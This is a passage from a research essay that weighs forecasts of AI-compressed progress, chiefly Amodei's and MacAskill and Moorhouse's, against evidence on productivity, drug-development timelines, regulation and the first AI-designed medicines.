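Two main explanations could account for large task gains alongside small national ones. The first is that AI can already raise productivity substantially, but firms have not reorganised around it. The second is that AI speeds up some steps but performs others too poorly to be useful, so waiting will not raise productivity unless the technology improves. Nearly every figure above is compatible with both explanations, and light use would keep the national effect small in either case.

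Business organisations tend to favour the first explanation. Gao (2026), writing for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, quotes Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum as saying that the technology is mature enough for many uses and that the problems lie in leadership, people and procedures. Nicholas Bloom, one of Yotzov's co-authors, told the same outlet that steam engines, electric motors, computers and the internet had almost no effect on the economy in their first five years. ChatGPT has been available for less than four years. But a technology that never had much effect would also show little in its first five years, so Bloom's comparison doesn't show whether generative AI will eventually have a large one.

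The best evidence for slow adjustment comes from He and colleagues' month-by-month estimates. A developer's output was about 1.5 times its earlier level after three months with AI and 2 times after nine. Brynjolfsson and Hitt had found a similar pattern with computers. But AI companies released three important new models during the study, so He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of practice from that of better models. They tested their method by adding a fake release in August 2025, a month with no real release. The fake release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so the method could not show how much the new models had contributed.

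Demirer and colleagues' results show that better technology matters too. Tools that complete lines of code raised releases by 10 percent, and agents that work alongside the programmer raised them by another 20 percent. The second increase came with more capable tools, so the limits of the older ones must explain at least part of the earlier shortfall, though developers may also have learned to use AI better over the same years.

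A cleaner test would give many firms the same AI model, have some of them reorganise, and follow them all for several years. If the reorganised firms pulled far ahead, delay would be the better explanation. The test would be difficult to run, because few firms would agree to keep using an old model while their competitors switched to better ones.

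## What do claims of AI-compressed progress say, and what delays do they allow?

The productivity studies so far cover AI tools that people already use. Claims of compressed progress, which hold that AI will deliver in a few years what would otherwise take many decades, concern much more capable systems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made one of the most detailed in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that AI could bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He described his predictions as educated guesses about a future in which everything goes right, and hoped they would be useful even if most of the details proved wrong.

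### The AI that Amodei assumes

Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin only when "powerful AI" exists. He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields that can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments. It can work alone for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. Its developer can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei summarised this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, and he set the question of timing aside.

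Amodei rejected two extreme views of what such a system could do. One is that it would transform the world within days, which ignores the time needed to build hardware and run experiments. The other is that it would add very little, because data and social factors already limit progress. He credited the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias with raising the second, though he doubted that either fully believed it.

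To find a position between the two, Amodei asked how much extra intelligence would help with a given task, and how soon. Economists ask similar questions about labour and capital. An air force short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for cells to grow may gain little from a cleverer scientist. He wrote that the closest economic research he knew of was the work on general-purpose technologies and the intangible investments that go with them. Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the J-curve, was among those who read drafts of the essay.

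### Five limits on intelligence

Amodei listed five factors that could limit progress even when intelligence is plentiful:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, people take time to communicate, and many experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements from accelerators to choose between them.
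- Intrinsic complexity. Small errors grow so fast in a chaotic system that even an enormous increase in computing power lets people predict only slightly further ahead.
- Constraints from humans. These include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thought that regulation or misplaced fear had held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

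The delays in the spread of electricity and computers, such as the time needed to rebuild factories and change how firms work, fall mostly under the speed of the outside world and constraints from humans.

Amodei expected these limits to constrain powerful AI heavily at first, but he thought it would increasingly be able to work around most of them. For example, AI might develop a laboratory method that replaces animal experiments, or speed up the construction of a larger particle accelerator. It might also help to reform clinical trials, or to set up new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. Some limits would never disappear, though, and physical laws would not change. He called the speed and order in which the limits loosen the key question.

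### A century of biology in a decade

The figure of 50 to 100 years rests on a claim about where progress in biology comes from. Amodei estimated that researchers make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in the field. His examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, a method for editing genes. He thought that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and that most other advances in biology and medicine would follow from them. At ten times the normal rate,

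10 × 5 years = 50 years of progress, and 10 × 10 years = 100 years.

Amodei gave four reasons for expecting a tenfold increase. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. Successful projects often began as small efforts that few people thought promising, so money was probably not the main limit. Many of the discoveries also do not depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

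Many biologists doubt that AI can do this much, because better analysis cannot make up for poor data. Amodei replied that he meant a virtual biologist that designs experiments, has robots or human assistants run them, and invents new ways to measure. Such a system could improve the data as well as analyse it. He pointed to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as early evidence from one narrow field.

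Amodei was open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although both would require progress at least 100 times faster than normal. His reason was that researchers must repeat experiments a certain number of times to learn what they cannot work out by reasoning. If each discovery takes four six-month rounds of experiments, and each round depends on the one before, no team can finish in less than two years, however clever its members are. But a thousand teams working in parallel could make a thousand discoveries in that time. Ten years would leave time for five generations of discoveries, each building on the last, while one year would not be enough for a single discovery.

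In this example the two years are a fixed delay that every discovery must pass through, but that does not limit how many pass through at once. Amodei thought of clinical trials in much the same way. He considered them too slow, but attributed much of the slowness to drugs that barely work and so need huge studies to show any benefit. For very effective drugs he expected a delay of about a year from start to finish, with a few attempts needed, and he thought this left plenty of room for a transformation within 5 to 10 years. He also believed medicine has an advantage over technologies such as nuclear power, because people generally use new drugs once they exist.

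His forecasts extend well beyond laboratory results to the prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, a possible fall of 95 percent or more in both cancer deaths and new cases, the prevention of Alzheimer's disease, and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. He expected neuroscience to find ways to cure or prevent most mental illness in the same 5 to 10 years. He thought the world might look much the same from the outside after these advances, even though people would experience it as far better. He also suspected that the overall pace he described was close to the fastest that society could absorb without extreme turbulence.

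### Poverty and government

Amodei was less confident that AI could reduce poverty and inequality than that it could invent new technologies, because economies are complex and depend on what people agree to do. He mentioned corruption, weak institutions, and patients who distrust effective treatments.

He was most hopeful about health. A malaria vaccine that people need only once would be much easier to distribute than a treatment they need after every infection, and altering mosquitoes could eradicate some of the diseases they carry. He guessed that perhaps half of the health benefits from AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He thought a good goal was for developing countries to be healthier by then than rich countries are today, even if rich countries were still ahead.

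For incomes, Amodei offered only a "dream scenario", in which developing economies grow by 20 percent a year, about twice the rate that several East Asian economies reached in the late twentieth century. Half of the growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI, and half from the spread of new technology. He put average income in sub-Saharan Africa at about $2,000 a year. If it grew by 20 percent a year, it would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, roughly the Chinese level he hoped the region could match. He stressed that this would not happen by default.

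He was even more doubtful about politics. He saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy and peace as he expected it to favour health, because it could help both sides in a conflict and would make propaganda and surveillance more effective. He suggested that AI might make courts more impartial and help people obtain public services they are entitled to, but he called these ideas vague and did not estimate how much faster political progress might become. In his conclusion, he imagined a revival of liberal democracy within the same 5 to 10 years, but as something people would have to fight for.

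Amodei also distinguished between technologies that individuals choose for themselves and those that require a political decision. He expected most people to accept new medicines and consumer products eventually, even if they complained at first. He thought collective decisions were more likely to block a technology permanently, as with nuclear power.

### What Amodei said in 2026

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a companion essay on the dangers of AI, on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). He repeated his definition of powerful AI and thought it could be only one or two years away. He now saw fast progress as a danger too, because new technology might change the world quickly enough to destabilise it.

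Dario Amodei was most specific about delays in an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*. He was about 90 percent confident that powerful AI would arrive within ten years, and thought there was a roughly even chance of it arriving within one to three. He was less sure how quickly the economy would respond. He thought AI could then take one or two years to bring in trillions of dollars of revenue, and he could "even stretch it to five years", though he was sceptical that it would take that long. In the slowest case he found plausible, powerful AI arrives in 2028 and revenue reaches the trillions by 2030.

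Amodei attributed this lag to the work of adopting AI inside companies. Software developers at small start-ups can start using a new tool immediately, while a large company first needs approval from its lawyers and security staff, and its leaders must explain the purchase to managers further down. Patel suspected that people blame such delays when the actual cause is weaknesses in the AI. Amodei answered that the delays are real, but that AI will still spread faster than any earlier technology.

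He gave no number of years for cures. He said that a drug must be discovered, manufactured, approved by regulators and delivered to patients, and he recalled that health workers were still trying to eradicate polio decades after a vaccine was invented. He expected most benefits of AI to spread more easily than the polio vaccine has.

Uncertainty about revenue limits how much computing power Anthropic buys. Data centres take a year or two to build, so the company must order capacity before it knows what its customers will spend. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in each of the previous two years, to around $10 billion a year. The table shows what would happen by the end of 2027 if the company planned for two more years of tenfold annual growth and committed to spending $1 trillion a year on computing.

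| Growth in revenue | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Share of a $1 trillion bill covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $100 billion | $1 trillion | 100% |
| Fivefold a year | $50 billion | $250 billion | 25% |
| Tenfold, but one year late | $10 billion | $100 billion | 10% |

Amodei said that Anthropic would go bankrupt in this situation even with revenue of $800 billion. The company had therefore bought enough computing capacity to support revenue in the hundreds of billions, accepting that it might not be able to serve all its customers if demand grew faster. He expected the industry's computing capacity to roughly triple each year, and yearly spending on it to reach several trillion dollars by 2028 or 2029.

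He also told Patel that AI might raise economic growth to between 10 and 20 percent a year. He said the figure came from his 2024 essay, but the essay gives such rates only when discussing developing countries.

In June 2026, Amodei described a different kind of delay in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argued that governments had designed drug regulation for a slower pace of innovation. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process, and AI would greatly increase the number of candidates. Without reform, he wrote, AI would "simply jam or overload this system". This is a limit on how many discoveries can be tested, approved or adopted in a year. Working on more drugs in parallel helps when each drug faces a fixed delay, but it lengthens the queue when capacity is limited. Amodei still expected very effective drugs to need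 smaller trials and to qualify for faster approval. He also urged regulators to decide in advance what evidence would persuade them to accept AI simulations in place of some tests.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, or between 2031 and 2036. His 2024 essay gave the same dates, since he thought then that his health forecasts might come true 7 to 12 years after the essay if powerful AI arrived early. But the 2024 forecast counted from the arrival of powerful AI, which he still considered a year or two away in June 2026. Counting from that arrival would give roughly 2032 to 2038.

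He also called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety research could keep up. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that companies need to pace development. Such a slowdown would push back the start of Amodei's 5 to 10 years.

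In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei restated his hopes for medicine and science and committed Anthropic to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on improving later models. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes this commitment and considers it hopelessly inadequate (Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Over six generations of models, the number he uses in his own reasoning, the waiting periods would add up to only 84 days.

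### A century of technology in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) make a broader claim than Amodei. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they argue that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress, across all fields taken together, in ten years or less. The period begins when AI systems can together do about as much of the mental work of research as all human researchers do. They expect this within two decades, and a summary on Forethought's website, where the paper appeared, suggests the acceleration may begin before 2030.

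Their argument compares how quickly the two kinds of research effort grow. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. The number of AI researchers that companies could run was growing about 25-fold a year in early 2025, because models were becoming ten times cheaper to run and the computing power available to run them was growing 2.5-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume in their conservative scenario that this slows to fivefold a year once AI matches human effort. Over ten years,

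5¹⁰ ≈ 10 million,

so total research effort would grow about ten-million-fold.

Progress would speed up much less than this because each field gets harder as researchers use up its easier ideas, and because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. After allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow 600- to 1,000-fold. They then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold because AI researchers would also have to wait for physical experiments, laboratory equipment and human drug trials. Their conservative scenario still provides about 1,000 times more effort than this higher requirement.

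The tenfold allowance is a judgement, and they give three arguments for it. Progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and areas that rely on simulation, even if medicine made no progress. AI could also do the equivalent of millions of years of human work to design the most informative experiments. Finally, developers could train AI specifically for research, whereas human brains evolved for other purposes.

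MacAskill and Moorhouse worry more about institutions being too slow to manage new technology than about institutions holding it back. They calculate that if the events of 1925 to 2025 had all happened ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They expect robots to build more robots and factories eventually, but think this would start relatively gradually because people would have to help build the first ones.

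### Discovery, availability and effect

These claims differ in whether they compress discovery, availability or effect. Discovery ends when researchers have shown that something works, and this point corresponds to invention among the five dates in the life of a technology. Availability begins when patients or customers can obtain it. Effect comes when it has changed health or incomes across a population. In the table, "none" means that the writer gave no number of years of progress.

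| Claim | Years of progress | Period | What is compressed | Delays admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024, biology and neuroscience | 50–100 | 5–10 years after powerful AI | Discovery, with availability and large effects on health in the same period | Repeated experiments; about a year per drug |
| Amodei, 2024, poor countries | None | 5–10 years after powerful AI | Availability of about half the health benefits | Corruption, weak institutions, distrust |
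| Amodei, 2024, democracy and peace | None | 5–10 years, if people succeed in bringing it about | Effect | Political conflict |
| Amodei to Patel, early 2026 | None | 1–2 years after powerful AI, at most 5 | Effect on AI revenue | Adoption inside large companies |
| Amodei, June 2026 | None | None | Availability of drugs | 7–8 years with regulators; overload without reform |
| Amodei, September 2026 | None | The next 5–10 years | Cures, without saying how many patients would have them | A deliberate slowdown in AI development |
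| MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025 | 100 or more | 10 years after AI matches human research effort | Discovery and development, averaged over all fields | Experiments, equipment, drug trials, slow institutions |

MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim could come true without any new medicines, but Amodei's could not, because most of his forecasts are about people's health. His lifespan forecast shows how long a discovery can take to have its effect. He thought scientists might find a way to double the human lifespan within the 5 to 10 years, but noted that nobody might know by then whether it worked.

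## What stands between an AI-made discovery and its use?

The boldest forecasts of compressed progress concern medicine, which also has one of the longest and best-documented paths from discovery to use. A new drug must pass laboratory and animal tests, three phases of human trials and a regulator's review before doctors can prescribe it. After that, somebody has to make it, pay for it and take it. AI that only speeds up discovery shortens only the first part of this path. How far the rest can shrink depends on what slows each stage. Some stages take time because the body must respond to a treatment, some because a reliable result requires enough patients, and others because of paperwork, money or the need for doctors to change their habits.

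### From target to approval

Most drugs act on a target, usually a protein involved in a disease. Researchers choose a target, look for a molecule that affects it, and refine the molecule until it seems worth testing in people. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a review of AI in drug discovery, puts the usual time for this work at three to five years. Animal safety tests and the first manufacturing work add roughly another year.

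Human trials then run in three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they test it in up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, usually in hundreds or thousands of patients. If the results are good, the company applies to a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

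In the next table, the durations from phase 1 to review are averages for 2011–2020 from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. The success rates are for 2014–2023 and come from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), a white paper from the data company Citeline. The last column is a judgement about the main cause of delay.

| Stage | Typical time | Share that pass | What mainly sets the pace |
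|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and a molecule | 3–5 years | Rarely published | Biology |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | About 1 year | Rarely published | Biology and rules |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 47.3% | Rules and money |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 28.0% | Biology |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 55.0% | Statistics |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91.8% | Rules |
| Manufacture | Overlaps with trials, but shortages can last years | n/a | Money |
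| Reimbursement | Months to more than two years | n/a | Money and rules |
| Uptake | Years to decades | n/a | Habit and money |

Multiplying the success rates gives

0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 ≈ 0.067,

so about one in 15 candidates that enter phase 1 reaches the market. The trials and review add up to 10.5 years. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives 10 to 15 years for the whole process from target to approval.

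Phase 1 lasts 2.3 years on average, although the FDA's guide, reproduced in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, puts the length of a typical phase 1 trial at several months. Part of the difference is that companies often run several trials in one phase, and cancer trials follow patients for longer. The rest is spent writing plans, signing contracts with hospitals, finding volunteers and raising money for the next trial. Better organisation could shorten all of these tasks.

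Phase 2 is the hardest stage to pass because it is usually the first real test of whether the drug's target matters in people. A failure there wastes years of work but does not necessarily delay other drugs, since companies with enough money can test many candidates at once. Failure rates also reflect companies' choices. Chancellor found that phase 1 success fell from over 75 percent in 2006–08 to below 40 percent in 2021–23, and attributed this largely to companies looking for signs of benefit earlier and dropping weak candidates sooner.

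In phase 3, the number of patients depends on how well the drug works. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real benefit, a trial needs about

patients per group ≈ 16 × (variation between patients ÷ average benefit)².

Suppose patients' blood pressure has a standard deviation of 12 points. A trial of a drug that lowers it by 3 points needs 16 × (12/3)² = 256 patients per group, while a trial of one that lowers it by 6 points needs only 64. So Amodei is right that very effective drugs can have much smaller trials.

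Small trials miss rare harms, however good the drug is. If none of *n* patients suffers a side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. With 64 treated patients, a side effect that harms one person in 25 could go unnoticed. To rule out a side effect that harms more than one person in 1,000, researchers need to treat about 3,000 people. Some trials also have to wait for the disease to develop. Researchers cannot show that a drug prevents Alzheimer's disease until untreated people in the same trial have had time to develop it, unless an earlier sign, such as a change in the blood, reliably predicts the disease.

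### After approval

Companies usually prepare to manufacture a drug while it is still in trials, but they can underestimate demand. Semaglutide, which Novo Nordisk sells as Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for weight loss, was in shortage in the United States from 2022 until early 2025. It was already approved for both uses, but the company did not yet have enough factories to meet demand.

After a drug is approved, a public health system or an insurer in most rich countries must agree to pay for it. Surveys by the European drug industry's trade association have found an average wait of about a year and a half between approval in the European Union and availability in a member country. The wait is around four months in Germany and more than two years in some countries.

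A cure may go unused even when insurers can buy it. The FDA approved sofosbuvir, a hepatitis C drug, in 2013. Combinations of such drugs cure more than 90 percent of patients in a few months. A course of sofosbuvir cost $84,000 at launch, and many insurers at first paid only for the sickest patients. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in 2023 that only about a third of Americans diagnosed over the previous decade had cleared the virus. Many of the others were poor, uninsured or rarely in contact with a doctor. This is a serious counterexample to Amodei's view that people generally use new drugs once they exist.

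### The 17-year figure

Writers on medical research often say it takes 17 years to get from research to practice. *How long does biomedical research take?* traces the number to three estimates, by Balas and Boren, by Grant and colleagues, and by Wratschko. All three arrived at 17 years, but they measured different, though overlapping, parts of the process. Balas and Boren added up the average times for a finished study to appear in a journal, reach reviews and textbooks, and become routine practice. A later study of British research on heart disease also arrived at about 17 years, but it counted from the spending on research, before the research began, to the gains in health.

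Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers that measured the lag between medical research and its use. They found few that were comparable, and concluded that the evidence was of limited value to research funders. The average lags also exclude discoveries that never reached patients or have not reached them yet.

The 17-year figure's relevance to claims about AI depends on which period it measures. If it is the time from a finished study to routine practice, faster science would not shorten it. If it is the time from funding to better health, it includes research that AI might speed up. The figure is good evidence that delays in medicine are long, but it is too vague to use for calculating how much time AI would save.

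### A vaccine in eleven months

The vaccines against COVID-19 are the best evidence that medicine can move much faster. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the coronavirus on 11 January 2020. The American company Moderna settled on its vaccine's design two days later, gave it to the first volunteer on 16 March, and began phase 3 on 27 July. Britain authorised the similar vaccine from BioNTech and Pfizer on 2 December, 326 days after the sequence appeared. Moderna received American authorisation on 18 December, after 342 days, so designing its vaccine instantly would have shortened the process by only two days.

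The design took two days because researchers had solved the hard problems beforehand. These vaccines use messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making proteins, to make the body's cells produce a harmless piece of the virus. Biologists identified messenger RNA in 1961, and in 1990 a team showed that mouse muscle would make proteins from RNA injected into it. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported that altering one of the RNA's building blocks stopped the immune system from reacting badly to it. Other researchers developed fatty particles to carry the RNA into cells, and work on a related coronavirus showed how to hold the viral protein in the right shape. The lag before the vaccines were used was 59 years counted from 1961, 15 years from 2005, and 11 months from the virus's sequence.

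Developers and regulators saved time in 2020 mainly by overlapping steps that normally follow one another:

- Moderna started human trials while animal studies were still running.
- Pfizer and BioNTech put all three phases into one continuous trial, and chose between candidate vaccines along the way.
- Regulators read the data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application.
- Companies manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The American government ordered 100 million doses from each of the two before either had phase 3 results.

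The pandemic also helped. Pfizer's main analysis compared about 18,000 people who received the vaccine with a similar number who received a placebo, and it needed only 170 cases of COVID-19, 162 of them in the placebo group. If the disease had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed about ten times as many people or ten times as long. Volunteers were plentiful, and governments took financial risks that companies normally would not.

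*Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* found that medicines for infections registered in the European Union over ten years had spent a median of 7.3 years in clinical development, against eight months for the fastest COVID-19 vaccines. While the vaccine trials were still running, *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* discussed whether a vaccine might reach use in 17 months instead of 17 years. The difference in development times shows how much of the usual time goes on running steps in sequence, finding money and waiting for enough infections. But several of the shortcuts used for the COVID-19 vaccines depended on an emergency, and governments could not have paid for every candidate drug in advance.

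COVID-19 vaccines took longer to deliver than to develop. By the end of 2021, about 58 percent of the world's population had received at least one dose, but fewer than 10 percent of people in low-income countries had. Two years later, the share in low-income countries was still only about a third. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply, the first Pfizer doses needed storage at around −70 °C, and many people refused vaccination or no longer saw the need for it.

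Polio shows how long this last stage can be. The United States licensed the Salk vaccine in 1955. American cases fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to fewer than 1,000 in 1962, so uptake took less than a decade in a rich country where parents feared the disease. The World Health Organization began its eradication campaign only in 1988, when polio paralysed an estimated 350,000 people a year. It aimed to finish by 2000, but wild poliovirus still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where recorded cases rose from 12 in 2023 to about 100 in 2024.

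Most polio infections cause no symptoms, so the virus can spread unnoticed and vaccinators must reach nearly every child. In some districts armed groups have banned or attacked them. Many Pakistani parents distrust vaccinators, partly because the CIA used a fake vaccination campaign in its search for Osama bin Laden. The weakened virus in the oral vaccine can also regain its strength where few children are immune. A vaccine that worked after one dose and could not spread would help with some of these problems, but it would not stop armed groups from banning or attacking vaccinators.

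### AI-designed medicines in late 2026

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed with AI, according to the AIAIAI.FYI tracker, a news site's compilation of other reports. The clearest test so far is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and is usually fatal. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to pick the target and design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the paper on this work, reports that this took about 18 months, less than half the usual time.

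In phase 2a, a small, early version of phase 2, 71 Chinese patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes it as a test of safety and tolerability. Average lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on the placebo, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. The smallest change that matters to patients is about 80 millilitres. The result is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could have shifted the averages, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that worsens over years.

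*Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (Insilico Medicine, 2026) announced in July that the phase 3 trial will enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) reported the first dose in September and quoted the lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, who expects three to four years from the start of phase 3 to approval if all goes well. If the hospitals enrol 15 patients a month, they need about 21 months to find all 320, and the last patient finishes 12 months later, so the company has complete data after about 33 months. It must then analyse the data and wait for the regulator. Enrolling 30 patients a month would save nearly 11 months, but the company can't shorten the 52 weeks unless regulators accept a quicker measure.

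Insilico settled on the molecule in early 2021, so work on the target began around 2019. Approval in 2029 or 2030 would come about 10 or 11 years after that. This is still within the usual 10 to 15 years, near the low end, even though the company used AI throughout the discovery stage.

Success rates could matter more than speed. *Redefining drug discovery* reports a 2024 analysis that counted 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase 1, of which 21 succeeded. In phase 2, about 40 percent of roughly ten molecules succeeded. If these rates held, 35 of every 100 candidates would pass both phases, compared with 13 at Chancellor's industry-wide rates. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* interprets the pattern to mean that AI is good at designing well-behaved molecules but has not yet made it easier to know which targets matter in a disease.

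The comparison is weak because the result comes from only ten molecules and is compatible with a true phase 2 success rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the objection that most AI programmes have worked on well-understood targets and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Small AI companies may also have stronger reasons than large drug makers to push a doubtful candidate into phase 2, because they have few others to show investors.

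Some drug candidates have already failed. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that a Recursion Pharmaceuticals drug showed limited efficacy, that Exscientia stopped a programme after a competitor's data looked poor, and that BenevolentAI cut 30 percent of its staff after its lead drug disappointed.

Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Alphabet spun out of Google DeepMind, has not yet tested a drug in people. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in 2025 that its first trials would begin by the end of that year. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* reported that several candidates were in the final laboratory and animal studies before trials. Isomorphic Labs (2026), announcing $5 billion in new funding on 17 November, still described its first programmes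 as heading "towards clinical trials".

The first AI-designed drug to win approval may be zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, which expects an FDA decision in the first quarter of 2027. In phase 3 it cleared the skin completely in over 35 percent of patients, more than 2.5 times the rate for a rival pill, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. Whether AI deserves the credit is unclear, because Nimbus, the company that discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. The phase 3 programme enrolled nearly 3,000 patients, far more than needed to show that such an effective drug works, because psoriasis rarely kills and regulators want strong evidence that a pill for it is safe.

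### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

American regulators have tried to shorten nearly every stage that rules control. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (June 2026) clarified how much manufacturing data a company needs before a first human trial. The agency says some companies had been submitting more than necessary and could save 6 to 12 months by stopping. It also proposed a pilot programme in which drug makers work with research institutions on their applications and submit them in parts. The programme formally began in September (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, has since reported significant public interest (RAPS, *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*).

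Competition with China is one motive for the American plan to speed drug research. In 2025, China's regulator halved its review time for some innovative drug trials, to 30 working days. Bilodeau (2026), in *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays*, questioned whether the American plan was enough to stop trials from moving to China.

Other changes are meant to shorten the pauses between trials. In April 2026 the FDA announced two cancer trials that report results to the agency as they come in, so that companies don't have to stop for months between phases, according to Akin's *FDA Makes Moves To Modernize Drug Development, Clinical Trial Paradigm* (2026). Rentosertib went through such a pause, with the first phase 3 patient receiving the drug 15 months after the phase 2a results appeared in a journal in June 2025.

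The most disputed change came in February 2026, when the FDA said that it would normally require one pivotal trial (the kind that decides approval) instead of two, along with supporting evidence. A pivotal trial can cost $30 million to $150 million, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*. But the second trial also guards against luck. By convention, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in one trial, and a

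1/40 × 1/40 = 1/1,600

chance of doing so in two independent ones. If 400 useless drugs reached phase 3, about ten would pass a single trial, but probably none would pass two. This risk grows if AI sends many more candidates into trials without raising the share that work. Deva Puranam, a former drug-industry executive, warned that the rule lets outlier results pass for breakthroughs.

The FDA's one-trial policy is a smaller change than it sounds, because 66 percent of the new drugs its main drug centre approved in 2024 already relied on one trial, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. The regulatory consultant Steven Grossman told BioSpace that single-trial approvals might not increase by much.

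The FDA also wants to review priority drugs in one to two months instead of six to eight, and it began awarding vouchers for these faster reviews in 2025. The Scientist's *New FDA Policies for Faster Drug Reviews Met with Mixed Reactions* reported 17 vouchers, three approvals and one rejection in the programme's early months. Aaron Kesselheim, a physician at Harvard Medical School, doubted that the agency had enough staff to work that fast without cutting corners.

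If the FDA sped up both early paperwork and final reviews as much as it hopes, a drug would reach patients roughly 10 to 19 months sooner, but most of the nine years of trials would remain. Changing what trials measure can save more time. Drugs that receive accelerated approval, which relies on an early sign such as a shrinking tumour, finish clinical development about three years faster, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. Some of that difference arises because promising drugs for serious diseases would move quickly anyway. An early sign also does not always predict longer life.

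### Mathematics and software

Mathematics has almost no physical steps, so discovery and publication can happen on the same day. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems. The average result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reported. Experts usually take months or years to accept a major result, and the panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed these results, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

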